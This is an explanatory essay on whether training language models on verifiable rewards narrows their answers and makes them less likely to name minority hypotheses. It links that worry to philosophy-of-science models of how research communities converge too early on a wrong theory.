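# Does training on checkable answers make AI models less willing to consider minority hypotheses?

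## Training on checkable answers, and what it could narrow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, an automatic check marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to train the current "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. The AI company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this training alone raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a US high school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

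When training rewards only a single right answer, the model gets no reward for naming the second most likely explanation. Some researchers suspect that such training narrows the range of answers a model produces. Philosophers of science have a similar concern about human communities, which can agree on a theory before anyone has properly tested its rivals. Both concerns raise the question of whether training on checkable answers makes AI models less willing to consider minority hypotheses, and whether this harms research that relies on those models.

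### From raw text to a finished model

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes this objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest of the six openly released models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and continues any text fluently, but it does not reliably treat a question as something to answer.

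Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but only the tokens of the answer count, given the question. Other models now write many of the examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2.3 million examples assembled for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Two models wrote most of the worked reasoning in those examples.

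Preference training usually follows. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments as a score, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less computation, trains the language model directly on pairs of a better and a worse response. The preferences don't have to come from people. DeepSeek used one of its earlier models to judge the 66,000 pairs used to train its helpfulness score, and Ettinger and colleagues treated a large model's response to each of 200,000 prompts as the better one and a very small model's as the worse.

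RLVR comes last in this order. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) writes the new reward as 1{y = y*}, which equals 1 when the model's answer y matches the reference answer y* and 0 when it does not. The program or answer key that checks for a match is called the verifier. For mathematics, the Olmo verifier tests whether two expressions are equivalent; for code, it runs test cases. Real training mixes also include prompts without this kind of check. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model are general conversation, where another language model grades the responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

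The whole process took about 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, including 47 days for pretraining and its extensions. The later stages are shorter and cheaper, and developers rearrange them freely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and did supervised fine-tuning last. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR. Developers often skip preference training when the goal is reasoning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. Narrow answers from a finished model could originate in any stage, but the worry here is about RLVR.

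### One step of the training

Training changes a model's policy, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible responses to a prompt. Researchers write the policy as π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is a response. Sampling a response means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

Suppose the problem is to find how many positive divisors 360 has. The training program samples eight responses. Three end in 24, the right answer. Two of these factorise 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiply 4 × 3 × 2, and the third lists the divisors in pairs. The other five end in 18, 18, 20, 22 and 23. The verifier checks the final answers and gives each right one a reward of 1 and each wrong one a 0, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is +0.625 for a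 right answer and −0.375 for a wrong one. The update changes the parameters to make the tokens in the right responses more probable and those in the wrong responses less probable. The program then moves on to other problems and samples from the slightly altered policy.

Ettinger and colleagues calculate advantages this way. DeepSeek and the K2 Team also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the two figures in the example to +1.29 and −0.77. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step and trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while the K2 Team used between 8 and 128 responses per prompt. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the Olmo and K2 programs discard such groups.

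The reward does not depend on how a response reached its answer. DeepSeek chose this to avoid tying the model to human habits of reasoning. The factorising method and the listing method both receive a reward of 1, and a correct response that uses a new method receives no more than one that repeats an old method. According to *What Broke & Why*, training reshapes attempts that a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes. If a method appears in one response out of twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses will not include it.

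The choice of problems also has an influence. For the smaller Olmo model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem before training and removed the problems that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. The K2 Team removed easy and faulty problems from its reasoning data, and it counted ambiguous questions with several correct answers as faulty. It presumably did so because a verifier with a single answer key would mark some right answers wrong, but this also screens out questions on which two answers are both defensible. A reward can instead give credit for expressing doubt. In a different part of *K2-Horizon*'s training, the response "I don't know" scores 1 on questions that the model should decline and 0.25 on questions that have an answer, while a wrong answer scores 0.

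### What pass@k measures

The usual yardstick for such models is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. The standard estimate comes from Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. For the divisor problem, with n = 8 and c = 3, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.64 and pass@4 is 0.93. A tempting shortcut takes 0.375 as the success rate of each separate try and computes 1 − (1 − 0.375)⁴, which gives 0.85; Chen and colleagues found that this shortcut comes out too low consistently. The estimate also presupposes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, that the n answers are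 independent draws from the policy.

If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at a large k, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough tries. If pass@k falls, the model can no longer solve some problems that it used to solve with repeated attempts. The K2 Team tracked both measures while training a specialist model for office work on tasks that a judge model graded. Pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. The gap between them halved, and the team concluded that most of the gain came from the model succeeding more often on the first attempt at tasks it could already solve, though it had also begun to solve tasks that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts.

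Pass@k does not measure how varied a model's correct answers are, so it cannot show whether the model considers minority hypotheses. Thirty correct answers by one method give the same score as thirty by ten methods. A second measure, coverage, is the share of all admissible answers or hypotheses that appear in a set of samples. If a patient's symptoms leave three diagnoses open and thirty samples all name the same one, coverage is one third. To calculate coverage, someone must first decide which answers are admissible.

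### What counts as a minority hypothesis

A minority hypothesis is an answer or theory that fits the evidence so far but that few experts, or few of a model's own samples, favour. An example from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) helps show what counts as one. Puri and colleagues trained a model to give several answers at once. Given the medical record of an underweight patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood, the model lists three possible diagnoses: tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.40, pneumonia with 0.30 and bronchitis with 0.30.

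Pneumonia and bronchitis are minority hypotheses here because neither is the favourite and nothing in the record rules either out. A sprained ankle would be an error, since it explains none of the symptoms, and a model loses nothing of value when it stops proposing it. The old theory that bad air causes such diseases is a fringe view, with few supporters because there is already a good deal of evidence against it. Whether a doctor should break the news gently or bluntly is at least partly a matter of taste, which no blood test or X-ray could settle. Models can become more uniform in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from a general measure of how varied their text is which kind of variety has been lost.

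The definition refers to the evidence *so far*, so new evidence, such as a clear chest X-ray, could turn pneumonia from a minority hypothesis into an error. Most minority hypotheses are false, and the reason to keep considering them is that a few are true. The definition also uses two standards, expert opinion and a model's sampled responses, which can conflict. A diagnosis that most physicians would put first may be rare in a model's responses, or vice versa. An experiment that counts samples therefore provides evidence about a model's own minority views, and only indirectly about those of a profession.

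### Four senses of entertaining a hypothesis

"Considering" pneumonia could mean several things for a model, and each needs its own test. Suppose the fair probabilities for the patient above are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

| Sense | Test | The model passes for pneumonia if |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Ask for the diagnosis, many times over, without mentioning alternatives | pneumonia appears in a reasonable share of the responses |
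| Produced on request | Ask for three possible diagnoses | pneumonia is on the list |
| Given credence | Ask how probable each diagnosis is | the figure for pneumonia is near 0.30 |
| Pursued | Let the model order examinations or search records, and log what it does | some of the effort goes into confirming or excluding pneumonia |

A model might answer "tuberculosis" in 98 responses out of 100 but list all three possibilities when asked for three. It would then fail a test of how much its answers vary but pass a test of whether it can list alternatives. Asked for probabilities, the same model might put tuberculosis at 0.90 and split the remainder, leaving pneumonia with a fifth or less of the probability it deserves. Another model might give pneumonia a fair 0.30 and then order only a tuberculosis test. A model could also gather evidence about pneumonia without ever naming it, by routinely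 ordering a chest X-ray.

Puri and colleagues found part of this pattern when they trained a model with eight billion parameters on these medical records, using ordinary RLVR with one diagnosis per response. They drew three separate responses per patient and scored how far the diagnoses differed, with 1 meaning that all three were distinct. The score was 0.62, but it rose to 0.99 when they asked the same model for three diagnoses in a single response. The model could therefore produce alternatives that were often missing when it gave one diagnosis at a time. Its credences were also poor, as its stated confidence in its diagnosis differed from its actual accuracy by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment did not measure pursuit, because the model could not order medical tests.

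A model's ranking of hypotheses can disagree with its stated confidences even within one response. In the reasoning before the three confidences above, the model ranks bronchitis below pneumonia as the less likely diagnosis, but then assigns both 0.30.

High marks on all four tests are not always desirable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that AI systems for research separate generating hypotheses from accepting them, so that they generate diverse candidates but apply strict standards before accepting any. On that view, a system can be right to propose a hypothesis, or even spend effort on it, while giving it a low probability. An unlikely hypothesis that is easy to test can be worth testing before a likelier one that is hard to test. A fall in credence therefore doesn't prove that training did harm if results on the other three tests hold up. Nor does a longer list of ideas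 prove that training did no harm if the model only ever tests the first one.

"Willingness" here refers to measurable behaviour. A model is less willing if, under stated conditions, it names minority hypotheses in fewer of its samples, leaves them off its lists, gives them probabilities that are too low, or spends less of its effort on them. An outsider can measure each of these without deciding whether the model has beliefs, reluctance or any inner life. The conditions must be stated because the medical example shows how much the wording of a single prompt can change the result.

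### The worry as five premises

The full worry is that RLVR could make science slower to correct its errors, and it depends on all five premises below. The first is about scientific communities and would hold or fail regardless of AI. The others are about models and the people who use them. If the second, third and fourth were true but the fifth false, a patient who asks a model about a cough would still have reason for concern.

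1. Communities that agree too fast lock in errors. Researchers learn about a theory largely by working with it. If they all move to the early favourite, evidence about its rivals stops coming in, and a false favourite may never meet the result that would unseat it. What protects a community is transient diversity, a period in which its members keep testing rival theories for long enough to find the better one before they agree. Premature convergence is agreement that comes before the tests have been able to tell the rivals apart.

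2. RLVR concentrates a model's answers in a similar way. This contains a claim about outcomes, that the policy ends up with most of its probability on fewer answers, and a claim about mechanism, that early success feeds on itself as it does in a hasty community, because the responses a model already favours are the ones that get sampled and rewarded. The patient with the cough shows where the pressure could come from. If exactly one diagnosis is right and the fair probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, a model that always answers "tuberculosis" earns an average reward of 0.40, and one that names each diagnosis in proportion to its probability earns only 0.34. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), reported that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as RLVR proceeds. Engineers know the phenomenon as entropy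 collapse, entropy being a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The K2 Team ran into it with its smallest model and added a bonus for entropy to the training of some of the specialists behind its largest.

3. What is lost includes live alternatives as well as mistakes. Any model that makes fewer errors will give less varied answers, because wrong answers come in many forms. That kind of narrowing is the purpose of the training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separate the two effects by measuring variety twice, once among all of a model's responses and once among the correct ones only. Variety that disappears from the second group cannot be put down to the removal of mistakes. The method needs an answer key, however, and on an open scientific question nobody yet knows which of the vanished answers were mistakes.

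4. The loss carries over to questions with no answer key. RLVR works on mathematics, code and similar material, whereas minority hypotheses matter most in medicine, history, economics and unsettled parts of the natural sciences. A model's behaviour there is a by-product of training on something else. By-products of this sort are hard to predict: Bhaskar and colleagues found that the reasoning skill that models acquire through RLVR transfers poorly to open-ended tasks such as outlining an essay. Whether a narrowed range of answers travels better than the skill does is a separate matter, and the premise is that it travels far enough to affect such questions.

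5. Researchers rely on such models enough for the loss to matter to science. One scientist with a narrow assistant can still read widely and argue with colleagues. The danger grows with monoculture, in which many people or systems depend on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that using several models may not help if all have learned from similar literature, because they may repeat the same consensus and the same mistakes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a concrete case from battery research: a system asked for ways to improve solid electrolytes, the materials that carry lithium ions in a battery without liquid, may favour two well-known families of compounds over less studied chemistries. Its explanation, though, is the literature the models learn from and the preference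 training that follows, so even a confirmed bias of this kind would leave open how much of it RLVR had caused.

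## How scientific communities settle on the wrong theory

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its work, whereas philosophers of science have mostly asked what a single scientist should believe on the available evidence. He began with a case from chemistry. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Kitcher's simplified version of the change. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that swaps the two figures. If every chemist rationally follows the better supported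 theory, they all follow the phlogiston theory that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's once the news has spread.

A community that works this way puts all its effort behind a theory that is barely ahead. Suppose ten chemists can try two approaches to a problem, and only one of the approaches can work. If all ten take the better approach, they have a 0.60 chance of finding the answer. If only seven take it, their chance falls to 0.55, but the other three have a 0.24 chance with the other approach. Splitting up therefore raises the community's chance of an answer to 0.79, although three chemists then spend their time on something they expect to fail.

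Kitcher thought that ambition could bring about such a split. Wu and O'Connor (2021) explain in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that, on his account, a scientist on a less popular project has fewer rivals for the credit. In the example, each chemist in the group of ten has about a 0.06 chance of making the discovery, so a lone chemist with a 0.10 chance on the second approach does better. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg dispute that this works in general. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the model behave quite differently, so it cannot show that rewarding whoever is first produces the best division of labour.

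Kitcher's argument supports part of premise 1 because it gives a reason to keep some people working on the less likely theory. It does not explain how an error becomes permanent, which can happen only if the choice of what to work on affects what the community learns.

### A model in which researchers learn only by trying

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model with this feature in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) introduces the model with a medical example. Doctors know the success rate of an old drug but not of a new one. They prescribe whichever they think is better and share their results with colleagues.

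1. There are two methods. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often than that, and nobody knows which. In fact B is better.
2. Each researcher starts with a random credence between 0 and 1 that B is the better method.
3. In each round, a researcher whose credence is above 0.5 uses B for a fixed number of trials. A researcher whose credence is below 0.5 uses A.
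4. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours, meaning the colleagues to whom they have a link. They adjust their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
5. The rounds continue until everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces two machines and can only find out how well each one pays by playing it.

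A community that uses B keeps collecting evidence about B, which will tend to confirm that B is better. But if the community uses A, no later result can correct the mistake, because trials of A provide no evidence about B and everyone already knows A's success rate. This can happen even though all the researchers in the model report honestly and update correctly on the evidence.

Their one limitation is that they never test a method they think is inferior. In the terms used earlier for entertaining a hypothesis, their pursuit follows their credence exactly, so they stop pursuing a theory as soon as their credence in it drops below one half. Real scientists are not this rigid, but they have reasons to lean the same way. Their careers reward present success, and they can learn as much from a colleague's trial of the doubtful method as from their own, without giving anything up. Everyone may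 therefore wait for someone else to run the trial.

### How an unlucky result spreads

Suppose that B really succeeds 60% of the time, and that a researcher has to decide whether its rate is 0.6 or 0.4. Her credence in 0.6 is 0.55. She therefore expects B to succeed 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 51% of the time, slightly more often than A, and she tries it ten times. It succeeds four times. To update, she compares how probable this result is under the two hypotheses:

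(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = 1.5⁻² ≈ 0.444.

Her odds on B were 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 0.444 gives 0.54, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.35. She now expects B to succeed only 47% of the time, so she goes back to A.

She has been only mildly unlucky. When the true rate is 0.6, the probability of four or fewer successes in ten trials is about 0.17. Five successes would have left her credence unchanged.

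Suppose she has two colleagues who also favour B, with credences of 0.60 and 0.65, and each of the three runs ten trials. If they share nothing, each has a 0.17 chance of giving up on B after the first round, so the chance that all three give up is 0.17 cubed, or about 0.005. If they share everything, each updates on the same thirty trials. Fourteen or fewer successes would then lower all three credences below 0.5, because fourteen successes and sixteen failures shift the odds by the same amount as four successes and six failures. The probability of getting fourteen or fewer successes is about 0.10.

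Sharing evidence lowers each researcher's risk of giving up on B from 0.17 to 0.10, as one would expect from better evidence. But it raises the risk that all three give up together from 0.005 to 0.10. If they do, and no one else is testing B, research on it ends.

A completely isolated researcher who wrongly abandons B has no way to discover her mistake. A few links to colleagues can correct this. Suppose the first researcher has dropped to 0.35 while a colleague, who never saw her bad result, keeps testing B. The colleague's next ten trials produce six successes, which is the average. That result multiplies the first researcher's odds by 2.25 and returns her to 0.55, where she started. A community with few links can therefore recover from bad luck, as long as the unlucky results do not reach everyone before better ones do.

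### What Zollman found

Zollman's 2007 simulations used a far harder problem than this. Method A succeeded with probability 0.5 and method B with probability 0.501, and the simulated researchers had to decide whether B's rate was 0.501 or 0.499. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. On average, B produces one more success per 1,000 trials than A, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. The researchers worked in groups of three to ten, connected in one of three ways. In a cycle, each had two neighbours. In a wheel, one central member was also linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone saw everyone else's results. Zollman also tested every possible network of six researchers. Adding links made groups agree sooner but also made them more likely to agree on the wrong method.

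The 2010 version dropped the assumption that a method could have only one of two success rates. Each researcher's belief about a method was now a beta distribution, which works like a pair of tallies, α for successes and β for failures. The expected success rate is α / (α + β), and s successes in n trials change the tallies to α + s and β + n − s. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2022) show that the larger the tallies are, the less new results change the belief. If both tallies stand at 2, three failures in a row cut the expected rate from 0.5 to 0.286. If both stand at 500, three failures cut it only to 0.499.

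Zollman drew the starting tallies at random between 0 and 4 and ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds. The cycle again did best, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The larger set of possible beliefs makes it easy to see how a community gets stuck on the worse method. If researchers start out correctly expecting one method to succeed 75% of the time, they have no reason to try another that they expect to succeed 25% of the time, even if its real rate is 80%.

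He then made the researchers more stubborn by allowing larger starting tallies. With an upper limit of 1,000, the ranking of the networks stayed the same. At around 3,000 the three networks performed almost equally well, and at much higher limits the complete network was clearly best. A researcher who starts with several thousand imaginary trials does not abandon a method after one bad round, so the community can share everything without settling too early. Stubborn researchers in a cycle did badly because they had strong opinions and too little evidence to overcome them. Many of these groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Either sparse links or stubborn beliefs can protect a good theory for long enough, but the two together can preserve the disagreement indefinitely, which is why the diversity needs to be "transient".

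Zollman's historical example, which Wu and O'Connor retell, is research on peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, researchers took seriously both stomach acid and bacteria as possible causes. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently successfully, but he could not publish his results and was eventually fined. Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

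The aftermath of Palmer's study closely resembles the model, since one influential negative result stopped the work that could have exposed the error. But the error had a different cause. Palmer used a stain that does not show this bacterium well, so examining another thousand biopsies the same way would not have helped. More trials of the better method will nearly always show that it is better in the model, whereas here someone also had to change the technique. In a community with fewer links, more people might have kept working on the bacterial theory, and one of them might have tried a silver stain earlier, but we cannot estimate how likely that was from the simulations.

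### How often the effect appears

Zollman believed that the networks would rank the same however much the two methods' success rates differed. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by repeating the simulations over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. With Zollman's 1,000 trials per round and a group of ten, raising B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.51 shrank the cycle's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points. At success rates of 0.525 and above, the cycle had no advantage.

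This is because telling a rate of 0.501 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about a million trials, while telling 0.51 from 0.5 takes about 10,000. Ten researchers who run 1,000 trials each and share all their results have enough data to detect the larger gap after one round, so they have little time to be misled.

Sparse links also helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and needed 20 rounds on average. The cycle reached it in 100% of runs but needed 1,977 rounds on average. Sparse communication would have prevented about nine wrong conclusions per thousand runs, but runs would have taken almost a hundred times as long on average.

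Larger batches of trials also reduced the benefit of sparse links. With B's rate at 0.51, the cycle's advantage was greatest when researchers ran few trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that communities need about the same total amount of data to agree whatever the batch size. With smaller batches, researchers reconsider more often and respond to short runs of bad luck that a larger batch would have averaged out. This suggests that researchers could avoid the problem without secrecy by waiting for more data before changing course.

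They conclude that sparse links help only when the methods have similar success rates, the community is small and each round brings little data. They never found the effect reversed in these simulations, so at worst the cycle was slower and no more accurate. Wu and O'Connor add that a policy based on the original result would be close to paradoxical, because it would restrict the flow of information in the fields where good data are hardest to get.

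A small part of the parameter space is not necessarily a small share of scientific questions, though, because nobody has sampled real research problems and measured how hard they are in the model's terms. Researchers also settle easy questions quickly, so the ones that stay open tend to be harder. Gabriel and O'Connor similarly kept the difference between their two methods at 0.001 because they wanted a problem that might challenge a community. The objection is most damaging to the general claim that scientists should communicate less. It doesn't settle how often a contested question is difficult enough for premature agreement to be a serious risk.

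A second objection concerns diversity itself. Borg and colleagues modelled research as argument. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman's recent survey of the field, includes their model among the alternatives. Each theory in the model is a branching set of arguments, which researchers explore one at a time. An argument from one theory can attack an argument from another, and further exploration may find a defence. The best theory has a defence against every attack, but it can look weak until researchers find those defences. In simulations published in 2019, communities explored three theories of 85 arguments each and chose between them by one of four rules. One rule favoured the theory with the most defended arguments, and another favoured the theory with the smallest share of undefended ones.

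In these simulations, fully connected communities were more accurate and faster than sparse ones. Diversity, measured as the share of rounds in which the community had not agreed, was associated with success only when researchers counted defended arguments. When they used the share of undefended arguments instead, communities that disagreed for longer did slightly worse. Making researchers more cautious about switching theories helped only in fully connected communities that counted defended arguments. In the other cases, it made no difference or did harm.

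The two models give different results largely because missing a message has different effects in each. In the bandit model, one batch of trials of a method is much like another, so a researcher who misses a colleague's results can make up for them later. In the argument model, researchers pass on only recent findings, so someone who misses the answer to an objection may never hear of it. Sparse networks therefore leave people with permanent gaps in what they know. Real fields have features of both models, though a clinical trial is probably closer to the bandit model than a dispute in theoretical physics is.

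The result is also weaker evidence against diversity than it seems. Under the more successful rules, researchers switched theories often and so learned a lot about each one. A measure that counts only disagreement at a given moment misses this kind of variety. A community may do well because its members work on different theories at the same time, or because each member works on several in turn.

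### Other ways to keep a rival under test

The objections seriously weaken the claim that scientists should talk to each other less, but premise 1 does not depend on that remedy. A later paper, *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025), compares five influences on how accurately a community chooses between theories: network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties. It finds that reducing the number of links is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often require substantial extra resources.

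Weak ties also matter in the model in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024), where the best action changes over time. People with strong ties learn quickly from each other, so they soon all take the same action and are slow to notice when it stops being the best. If the world changes fast enough, people in a network with only strong ties do little better in the long run than if they chose at random. A mixture of strong and weak ties preserves some useful diversity. This problem differs from Zollman's because the community may be right when it agrees and become wrong later.

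How well a group does also depends on how its members learn from each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks, reports a finding by Barkoczi and Galesic that groups do best when, of their network and their learning rule, one spreads ideas quickly and the other slowly. An efficient network works well when people follow the majority and less well when they copy whoever is currently most successful, because such copying spreads an early success very fast. It could narrow the range of theories a field considers even if nobody shared a misleading result.

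#### Confirmation bias

People tend to accept evidence that fits their beliefs and to avoid or dismiss evidence that does not. Psychologists mostly treat this confirmation bias as a fault. Gabriel and O'Connor added it to the bandit model to see how it affects a group. When a researcher in the model receives a colleague's results, she calculates the probability λ of those results given her current beliefs. She then accepts them with probability λᵗ, where t sets the strength of the bias. At t = 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 0.05, she accepts the results 22% of the time at t = 0.5 and 5% of the time at t = 1. She never rejects her own data.

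In 1,000 runs per setting, groups with a stronger bias of this kind reached the right conclusion more often but took longer, sometimes much longer. Like sparse links and stubborn beliefs, the bias helps because it keeps a bad batch from changing everyone's mind at once, so somebody goes on testing the better method. On easy problems the bias made little difference because most groups succeeded anyway.

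Gabriel and O'Connor call this level of bias moderate, but in their main simulations it excludes a great deal of evidence. Each batch contains 1,000 trials, and when a method succeeds about half the time, even the most likely number of successes has a probability of only about 0.025. At t = 1, a researcher would therefore discard more than 97% of what her colleagues send her, including most of the results that agree with her. Part of the benefit may come from ignoring colleagues in general, which amounts to cutting links. A second version of the model, in which groups with more bias also did better, is more convincing on this point. In that version, researchers look only at which method a batch favours, and accept the batch according to how likely they think that method is to be better.

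In a third version, researchers refused to consider any result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold. A very low threshold did no harm and sometimes helped slightly, but higher thresholds removed the benefit and divided the group into camps that no longer influenced each other. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) call this outcome polarization, meaning that subgroups keep stable, opposing beliefs despite extensive debate. With a high threshold, polarization occurred almost every time, and fewer individuals ended up with true beliefs. A bias can usefully delay agreement if people remain at least slightly open to persuasion, but otherwise it prevents agreement.

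#### Choosing between the mechanisms

A bias can help a group without being a good way to run a laboratory. Wu and O'Connor compare the mechanisms that modellers have proposed and ask which a real scientific community could or should use.

| Mechanism | How it keeps a rival under test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links between researchers | Misleading results reach fewer people | Good results also travel slowly, and scientists expect each other to share |
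| Confirmation bias | Researchers stay with a theory after bad news | Strong bias splits the community for good |
| A dominant group ignores a marginalized one | The dominant group has less evidence and explores for longer; the marginalized group learns from all of it | It is unjust, and the dominant group learns worse |
| Companies keep their results secret | Outsiders have less evidence and explore for longer | Only the companies benefit |
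| Funders pay for unpopular research | Some laboratories test the rival while everyone shares results | Someone has to judge which projects deserve support |
| Funding by partial lottery | Some projects that reviewers find unpromising receive money | Chance does not guarantee the right amount of diversity |

Wu and O'Connor favour the last two. Decision theorists have worked out good strategies for a single gambler at the slot machines. The simplest is to usually play the machine that looks best and occasionally try another. A scientific community could do the same by keeping most laboratories on the leading theory and a few on its rivals, and sharing all results. The rivals would then be tested without anyone having to be stubborn or badly informed. In the bandit model, funding separates credence from pursuit, because a scientist can test a theory she considers unlikely if somebody pays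 her to.

In a variant of the model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, eight researchers use the method with the better record most of the time and try the other with probability ε. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it and found that the cycle did better when ε was 0.05, while the complete network did better when ε was 0.35. Sharing all results therefore helped once individuals explored enough on their own. Here too, the differences between the networks shrank as the better method became easier to recognise.

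Individuals are unlikely to explore this much without encouragement, since each trial burdens the person who makes it but benefits everyone. Wu and O'Connor list further obstacles. A laboratory with expensive specialised equipment cannot easily change topics. Scientists who spend their careers on unpromising theories will usually receive less credit, so a fair system would have to compensate them. A doctor convinced that one treatment is worse may not be allowed to enrol patients in a trial of it. Prolonging a debate can also be harmful. Tobacco companies, for example, promoted legitimate research that suggested smoking might be safe, to keep the question looking open.

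### When premise 1 holds

The models support premise 1 under three conditions. First, the problem must be hard to settle with the evidence that arrives before people commit to a theory. Second, the rival theories must perform similarly enough that ordinary bad luck can make the better one look worse. Third, evidence about a theory must come mainly from people working on it. Zollman now includes the first two conditions when he states the general lesson, which is that varied search helps on difficult problems but has little value on easy ones, which individuals are likely to solve for themselves.

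Experiments with people give this some support, though on a different kind of problem, which modellers call landscape search. Solutions are points on a terrain, and height stands for quality. If the terrain is rugged, a group that heads for the nearest hill may never find the highest one. According to Zollman, several experiments have found that limiting what participants see of each other's solutions can improve the group's performance, because they try more varied things. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six built up a technology in stages. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced levels, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. Wu and O'Connor also cite a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts in which sparsely connected groups generally did worse. These experiments show that the effect can occur among real people,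 but they involved small groups working briefly on artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how common it is in science.

Landscape problems also give a stronger reason for diversity than bandit problems do. In a bandit problem, the only reason to test an apparently inferior method is that it may turn out to be better. On a rugged landscape, a method can be truly inferior and still lead to a better one. Wu and O'Connor imagine doctors who stop studying a drug because it does worse than its rival, although it would have been very beneficial in combination with another therapy. Researchers at the frontier rarely know which kind of problem they have, so they cannot easily calculate how much diversity they need.

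The third condition best explains why errors last, but it does not hold in many parts of science. Theories often overlap, so a test of one gives evidence about another, and sometimes a single experiment can decide between two rivals. In these cases, a community that agrees on the wrong theory will keep finding evidence against it in its ordinary work. The risk of a lasting error is greatest where testing a theory requires special instruments, patients or techniques that researchers who do not believe the theory have no reason to use.

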